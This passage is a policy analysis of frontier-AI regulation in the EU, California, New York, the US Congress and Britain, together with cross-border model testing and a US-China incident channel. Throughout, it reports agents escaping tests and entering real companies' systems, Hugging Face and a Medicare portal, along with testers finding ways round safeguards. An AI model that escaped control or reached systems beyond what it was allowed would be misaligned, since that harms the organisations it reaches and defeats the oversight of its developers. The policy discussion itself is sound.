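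The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, or comply another way. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and amendments in 2026 made its text similar to California's.

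| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models presumed to carry systemic risk above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers above the same two thresholds |
| Published plan | Not in the Act; code signatories give theirs to the AI Office | Yes, and the developer must follow it | Yes, and the developer must follow it |
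| Testing | Required, including attacks on the model | No set tests; large developers publish a summary of their risk assessments at launch | Broadly as in California |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not in the Act; the code usually calls for outside evaluators | No | No |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues |
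| Power to stop a release | Yes: restrict, withdraw or recall | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026; models already on sale have until August 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) groups the three state laws as measures on AI oversight, transparency and accountability.

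The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. The fines differ much more. The European maximum is €15 million for companies with turnover of up to €500 million, and 3 per cent of turnover for larger ones. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of €600 million in Europe, but only $1 million for a violation in California. The bad publicity from a Californian lawsuit would probably hurt such a company more than the fine.

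### What the European law has produced

The Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until a year later, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand access to a model and evaluate it. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when these powers began, roughly a third as many as AISI's technical team.

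The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty companies received questions on copyright. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq's article puts the number of companies asked about copyright at more than thirty.

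It is unclear whether the companies had to reply. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, notes that these were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for finished AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, though it may not answer one falsely. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a developer that fails to comply with a request for information, so a company that ignored one would have risked a fine.

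The safety questions concerned how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models already on the market. Virkkunen called both legal obligations, which goes a little further than the Act. Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model and attack it in tests, but a recital accepts internal as well as external testing. The code asks for outside evaluators in most cases, so a developer that signed it would find it harder to defend a launch without outside testing than one that had not signed.

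On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about agents that had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act requires developers to report incidents but sets no clear minimum standard for monitoring agents during tests.

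Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" the two companies in October. Virkkunen used the word more narrowly a month later, calling an investigation a possible next step. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on 24 November that the Commission was still asking questions and that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. The lack of a fine after less than four months proves little, since the Commission took two years to fine the social network X under its law on online platforms.

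### Whether the AI Act covers a test that goes wrong

The best-known incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing their models. On 18 September, Google disclosed another, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports a disagreement over whether the Act covers testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, argue that its rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

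The Act's text partly supports each side. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before the developer places it on the market. The exclusion would not clearly apply if an escaped agent ran on a model already on the European market. It also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial outside a laboratory, which poorly describes an accidental escape. The Commission's case is weakest for a model that the developer has never released, and developers are likely to run their riskiest tests on such models.

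Unlike the American states, the Commission can stop a release. On 11 September, Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that raising a recall in connection with specific incidents was new. A recall would work on a closed model, since the company could switch off European access. The Act does not exempt open models with systemic risk, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, but a recall would not reach copies that had already been downloaded.

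European officials also depend on the US government, because a legal right to evaluate a model is of little use while another government forbids the company to hand it over. They waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export-control orders, and an EU official admitted to the news agency AFP that this could happen again.

### What the state laws have produced

SB 53 has applied for almost a year. Its main achievement is making a large developer's own safety framework enforceable. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its published framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. If a company broke a promise it made at Seoul, nobody could sue it for that alone. But a company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 would not stop a developer from dropping a promise to pause, as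 Anthropic did in February 2026.

The public cannot yet judge whether the incident reports are useful. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish an anonymised summary until 2027. A low count in that summary would be hard to interpret, because the definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal are not known to have injured anyone. Those cases would qualify only under another part of the definition. One such part covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if it does so outside a test meant to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

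New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so it has produced no incident reports or fines. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped this ban but added an office whose staff will oversee developers full time. California has no such office.

### Why Congress has not passed a law

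Congress has had bills to choose from. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing of advanced models at the Energy Department before release. The main proposals of 2026 were lighter:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require model documentation, risk-management frameworks and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers.
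- **The AI Kill Switch Act**, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require frontier companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down a model in a catastrophic emergency.
- **The AI Incident Reporting Act**, also from Moran, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. For the most serious incidents, the department would have 48 hours to notify Congress.
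- **The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act** is a discussion draft on transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A kill switch would have helped with some of the summer's incidents, but only after someone noticed them, which took OpenAI weeks in the Medicare case. It also can't shut down a model running from a stolen copy of the weights.

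Congress has been divided since 2025 over whether a federal law should override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That case will reveal little about SB 53, which concerns catastrophic risks.

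Supporters of a single national rule argue that a company should not have to follow fifty versions of the same duty. This worry is reasonable for AI law in general but weaker for frontier safety, where New York has largely copied California, so a developer can write one framework and track two reporting deadlines. Supporters of the state laws fear that Congress will cancel them and replace them with weaker rules or none. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026, which appears to be the Great American AI Act, that would override certain state laws only temporarily. A time limit makes the compromise easier to accept, since the states would regain their powers if the federal system failed.

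The President has also given Republicans little reason to compromise. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. His administration has a voluntary review, export controls and direct access to company leaders, and a statute would put conditions on how it uses all three.

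### Britain's promised bill

In August 2023, before AISI existed, a UK House of Commons committee recommended a "tightly focused" AI bill that autumn and warned that otherwise an election might delay one until the end of 2025, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The Conservative government preferred to set principles for existing regulators. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July mentioned "appropriate legislation". No bill followed, and in 2025 ministers put off the plan in favour of a broader bill that would also deal with copyright.

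On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI Act and proposed a statutory body with authority to test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that one body for every sector might lack the specialist knowledge that fields such as healthcare require. This objection is weaker against a regulator limited to frontier developers, because the same few models are used in every sector.

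Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) took a stronger tone, writing that Britain could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the risks. But the only legislation he named was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

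### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The fullest British proposal is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. It lists ten gaps in British law. The laws already compared at least partly address several of them.

| Gap in British law | Nearest existing rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | California defines a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) but lets companies set their own thresholds |
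| Power to get access to models | EU |
| Independent checks on safety claims | EU code, in most cases |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | California requires regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Safety evidence before release | EU code and California, at or before launch |
| Compulsory incident reports | EU, California and New York |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | EU |
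| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No special rule, though the EU does not exempt risky open models |
| Liability and redress | The EU shelved its planned AI liability rules |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California, and an EU reporting tool |

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the limits. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and tests, delay or prohibit releases, and suspend services. These powers would apply while a company is still developing a model, which would avoid the argument over Article 2(8) in Brussels.

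Former employees told the committee that commercial pressure, contracts and money discourage staff from raising concerns. Developers told it that they would not release unsafe models. Both groups may be sincere, since each company decides for itself what counts as unsafe.

Byrne got a first response on 30 November, when he questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham at a hearing. Burnham set out four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks with rapid incident reports, checks by independent experts who might work inside the companies, and AI for good. Byrne said they echoed his committee's report. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* presents the four principles as the basis for an international agreement and calls for companies to be transparent. Neither text includes a promise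 of a bill. Governments normally have two months to respond formally to a committee report, so the formal response is due in January 2027.

Britain's testing success partly explains the delay, since a minister can reasonably fear that developers would be less frank with AISI if testing were compulsory. Britain also has little leverage because most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, outside its jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledged. A British law could bind them as a condition of selling in Britain, but a company might respond by launching there late. In October Narayan told Parliament that officials had been working with the companies and the US government to "retain" AISI's early access, a word that suggests ministers did not think the access was guaranteed.

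### Legislating now or waiting

The case for acting now is that if Parliament waits for a disaster, it may then need a year or more to pass a bill, and the new regulator will need time to hire. Burnham said that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Greater attention after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions may explain part of the increase, but nothing suggests the number is about to fall. Some developers also want rules. IBTimes UK reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published principles for legislation in November that included testing, audits and independent evaluators.

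Opponents of legal duties can point out that the EU has a law, an enforcement office and the power to impose very large fines, yet still learned of some incidents from newspapers. That is a good reason not to expect too much of a statute, but it doesn't justify having none, because the Commission could demand answers from OpenAI and Anthropic in November, whereas a British minister could only ask for them.

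People who prefer to wait think legislators will write the wrong duties into law. A hurried definition of "incident" or "frontier model" could burden companies for years and still fail to cover the danger. Europe also provides evidence for this view, since it postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, told the Lords in June that existing regulators should apply general principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

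A legislature can avoid much of this by putting in the statute only what is unlikely to change, such as a right of access, a duty to report and a limited power to delay a release, and letting a regulator revise the thresholds and test methods as the technology changes. The EU's code of practice works roughly this way. This approach gives officials a great deal of power, so companies would need a right of appeal and Parliament would need to see the rules.

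On balance, the stronger case is for a narrow law now. The information duties would be a small burden on a large developer, and officials know enough to define them. The power to stop a release is harder to justify until somebody can specify what evidence a regulator would need to use it. Without that standard, a British regulator could repeat Washington's mistakes with Fable 5, even though it would have clearer legal authority.

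### A dangerous capability two weeks before launch

Suppose an American developer with $20 billion in revenue plans to release a closed model on 15 March 2027. On 1 March its testers find that the model can break into a well-defended company network without help. The model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the company sells in Europe, California and New York.

In California, the company must follow its own framework. If the framework forbids release without stronger safeguards, launching on time would break the law, but if it only commits the company to "consider appropriate mitigations", the launch is probably lawful. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessment by launch day, though it may redact what the law allows for security. It does not have to tell the Office of Emergency Services about the discovery on 1 March, because a capability found in a test is not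 an incident. The company might mention the discovery in its next routine summary of risks from internal use, which might not come until after the launch. The result would be much the same under New York's rules, and neither state could block the release.

The European rules require more. The company must assess and reduce the risk before selling the model in Europe. If it has signed the code, it must also judge the remaining risk acceptable by its own criteria and normally give the AI Office a report on the model by launch. The Commission could demand information, evaluate the model and order restrictions, but an evaluation unit of a few dozen people would struggle to do this in two weeks, even if the company called on the first day. The company could launch in America on 15 March and hold the model back from Europe. That would prevent European customers from misusing it but would not protect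 European networks from attackers elsewhere.

No general law would require the developer to tell the federal government or AISI about its discovery. The developer could volunteer the model for review under Executive Order 14409, but agencies may ask for up to 30 days, so it would have to choose between a full review and its launch date. The Commerce Department could impose export controls if it heard about the discovery.

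If an agent escaped during the same test and copied a hospital's files without hurting anyone, California might still not count this as an incident. The EU's code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, if the Act covers the test.

Among the American bills, Moran's comes closest to solving the original problem because it would require reports of dangerous capabilities as well as incidents. If the seven days began on 1 March, Commerce would receive the report by 8 March, a week before the launch. Commerce would still need testers to check the finding in that week and legal authority to delay the release if they confirmed it. The British committee's regulator would have the power to delay, and AISI could supply the testers, but only if the developer had already given them access to the model.

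## Coordinating tests and rules between countries

A model that goes on sale in San Francisco is often available in London the same day, and a criminal in a third country can use it to attack a hospital in a fourth. There are too few skilled testers for every government to run its own tests, and developers have little time for testers before a launch.

Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so governments elsewhere depend on access that others can withdraw. The United States has legal power over its own developers but spends far less on testing than Britain, whose testers have no such power. In November 2026 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called for more international cooperation on testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

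### The American and British memorandum

Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, announced the American institute at Bletchley in November 2023 and promised a "formal partnership" with the British one, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*. On 1 April 2024 she and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding that was not legally binding. The institutes agreed to develop a common approach to testing, share what they learned about models, explore staff exchanges, and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model.

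AISI soon used the arrangement to share its results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American institute, which did not yet have its own agreement with Anthropic. By autumn both institutes had access, and they tested an upgraded Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

The Sonnet tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The American testers used 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 13 of them (32.5 per cent), and the best of the other models they tried solved 14 (35 per cent). The British testers used 47 challenges, most of them private. The upgraded Sonnet solved 36 per cent of the apprentice-level tasks, compared with 29 per cent for the next best model. A government that saw only one of these results could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the new model was better at hacking. Both teams also found ways round the model's safeguards.

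The institutes tested o1 on the same subjects except safeguards. It solved 18 of the 40 public hacking challenges, including every challenge that any comparison model had solved and three cryptography problems that none of them had. That was four more than the best comparison model. If two equally good models had different results on four challenges, one or the other would solve all four about one time in eight, so this is only modest evidence that o1 was better.

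The institutes mostly ran different tests. This gave them a broader view of each model, but neither was checking the other's results.

In September 2025 the British and American governments signed a technology deal that included cooperation between their AI institutes. The United States suspended the deal that December during a trade dispute, but the testers kept working together, and in July 2026 they jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. In October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named the American centre as a partner.

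It is harder to tell whether the institutes still jointly test American models before release. They tested Kimi K3 after its release. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, reports that both governments reviewed Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch, but that doesn't show they shared the work.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced another partnership with the United States in September 2026, this one to use AI to defend critical infrastructure, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. The partnership could help both countries repair their systems, but it does not guarantee AISI access to the next model.

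### Getting the same result in different laboratories

An international network of AI institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China did not take part. The members wanted to learn whether one country could rely on another's test results.

Two laboratories can get different scores from the same model for ordinary reasons. One may run a compressed copy of the model, allow it more tokens, word the questions differently or mark partly correct answers more generously. Scores also vary by chance. If a model's true success rate is 40 per cent and each laboratory gives it a different set of 100 equally difficult tasks, their scores will differ by ten percentage points or more about one time in six, even if both laboratories do everything correctly.

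In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers led the testing of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. They assessed its academic knowledge, its ability to answer from a supplied text without making things up, and its performance in several languages. They found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results. An open model suits such exercises because every laboratory can run the same copy, whereas a developer may update a closed model between countries' tests.

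The second exercise, published in June 2025, tested two models' safeguards in ten languages. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. The institutes had both people and AI models mark the answers, and the two sometimes disagreed. A third exercise, published that July, tested AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. Its testers concluded that they had to examine what an agent did as well as count its successes.

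These exercises were more useful for improving methods than for deciding whether a particular model was dangerous. They suggest that a government can't safely rely on another country's test score without knowing details such as the model version, the token limit and the marking rules. AISI's confidentiality agreements with developers may prevent it from sharing all of these.

AISI also provided the secretariat for an international review of the science of AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The review's drafting team drew on experts from 30 countries, the United Nations and the EU, according to the institute. Governments without their own testers can use the review to learn about published research, but not about unreleased models.

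Political support for this work weakened in 2025. In February, Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) reported that G7 leaders mostly discussed AI as a source of growth when they met in June, although Britain and Canada agreed on a partnership between their institutes at the same time. In December the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

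### What the June order meant for allies

Even a good testing agreement does not guarantee an ally continued access to a model. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the US export-control order of June 2026, allied organisations lost access to models they were using to find flaws in their own systems. The first exemption went to listed American organisations, so allied defenders had to wait until the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Read literally, the order also applied to most of AISI's testers, who are foreign persons under American law.

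Elly Rostoum of CEPA writes that the order angered Europeans and showed allied governments that Washington could cut off the American models they build on, without warning or any real means of appeal. EU officials waited months to test Mythos. The British government mostly sought closer ties with Washington, through the infrastructure partnership and talks on keeping AISI's early access. Neither the EU's legal powers nor Britain's good relations with Washington would stop another order.

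Some foreign developers treated the shutdown as a sales opportunity. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that three announcements were responses to the order: Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the next day, an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government the day after that, and a Japanese model whose developer advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The advertising may well have been a response, but no developer can train a frontier model in a day or two, so at least some of these models must have been close to release already.

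They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, Chinese open models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The figures don't measure the effect of an order that lasted 18 days. The models' low prices could explain much of the rise, and OpenRouter's customers may not be typical.

A government that switches to an open Chinese model has a copy that the US government can't turn off. But the model may be less useful for defence, since AISI and CAISI found such models months behind the best American ones at carrying out long attacks. A cautious ally might therefore use an American model for daily work and keep an open model ready for emergencies. The United States could reduce the need for this backup by exempting allied government testers and named defenders from any future emergency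 order from the day it takes effect.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments described the same dialogue slightly differently. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November". China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

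The United States and China had settled very little about how the channel would work. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That falls well short of an agreement to test models together. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

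If an American AI agent escaped from a test and disrupted a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect an American intelligence agency. The US government could prevent retaliation and further damage by promptly explaining what had happened and sharing enough technical detail to help stop the agent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, says the planned US-China incident channel would probably cover an accidental attack on a hospital, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

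But Washington can only report incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States has no general federal requirement to report such incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took weeks to learn what its own agent had done, so a hotline would not have made that warning arrive any sooner.

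The two sides may also hesitate to share the details that would make a warning useful, because those details could reveal how their best models work. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship can support. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

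Even a limited communication channel could be valuable if officials use it before an emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. The two governments could start with an exercise based on a fictional incident. This would show whether the right people answer and whether both sides mean the same thing by "incident", and neither side would have to reveal anything about a real model.

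### AISI's letter and the Manchester Compact

Britain wants a much broader agreement through the G20, which comprises 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), Burnham first announced the plan on 22 September 2026 and presented Britain as an honest broker. He raised the plan again on 30 November, with a warning from AISI.

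The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had written to him the day before about the growing use of AI to develop more AI. They worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds a more capable successor, which then builds another, with little or no human involvement. They wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

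Anthropic reported that Claude did most of the work in 26 per cent of its research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Inc. Russia's account of the letter, each OpenAI researcher was directing agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work per day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. These figures show a large change in how the companies work, but not necessarily a sixfold increase in the speed of research, because people may discard much of the agents' work.

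The directors acknowledged that much of the evidence came from the developers' own estimates. They also said that progress could slow because of shortages of computing power or training data, or because models have difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. The companies had not reported any fully autonomous development of a new model. The letter is therefore a reason to prepare for such development, but weaker evidence of when it might begin.

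It also identifies a problem for international testing. Developers increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, and may never sell some of them. Britain or the EU can make testing a condition of selling a model in its market, but it has much less leverage over a model that an American company uses only internally. Only the government of the country where the developer is based may be able to require access.

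On 30 November, Burnham gave MPs four principles, which 10 Downing Street calls guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and AI for good. He wants G20 leaders to agree on them in a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

None of this is yet an international agreement. Britain has committed to raising the subject, offered AISI's expertise to other countries and asked companies to cooperate. On 4 December, a Politico report relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* said that few people knew what form the compact would take. It said Burnham would probably make no substantial move at the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December, where he takes over the G20 presidency from Trump, and would begin private talks instead.

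American opposition is the most obvious obstacle to the compact. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The compact may not need a new body, because existing institutes could carry out the tests. One person familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the government needed something like a "coalition of the willing". A coalition without the United States and China could share test results and buy models on common terms, but it would leave out the two governments with the most power over leading developers.

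The first guardrail may be the easiest to agree on, since Xi said in Washington that AI should always remain under human control and Bessent spoke in November of keeping human judgment in command. It may also be the hardest to test, because both governments could sign such a statement without changing what any developer does. The second and third guardrails would be easier to check if the compact specified how many days a developer has to report an incident, which governments must be told, and what records an independent expert may read.

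Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the Manchester summit. Before the Miami meeting, AISI plans to publish draft standards on monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research, and managing risk. The standards will be voluntary, and AISI said in October that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers. If CAISI adopted the same standards, developers could prepare one set of evidence for both governments, even if the G20 never agreed on a compact.
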